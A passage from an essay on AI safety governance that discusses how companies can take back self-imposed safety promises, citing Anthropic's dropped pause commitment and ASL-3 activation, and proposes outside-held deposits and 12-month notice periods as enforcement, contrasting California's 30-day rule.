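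### Promises that companies take back

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can cancel any promise it has made to itself. A forecast trigger might make this easier, because managers would learn early that an expensive duty is coming. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its leaders expected to reach the next danger levels within two years.

Commitments triggered by a forecast usually require a company to start building something, which costs much less than stopping. This makes the company more likely to keep them, and Anthropic did carry out the cheaper part of its policy when it activated ASL-3. But these smaller commitments also protect against less.

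Someone outside the company also has to enforce its commitments. A deposit works if an outside body controls the money and the company can't get it back by rewriting the policy. A notice period would also help. If weakening a commitment took effect only after 12 months, a company that needs nine months to build a safeguard could not escape a trigger that forecasters already expected it to meet, and regulators would have a year to object. Under California's law, by contrast, a developer may change its framework first and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
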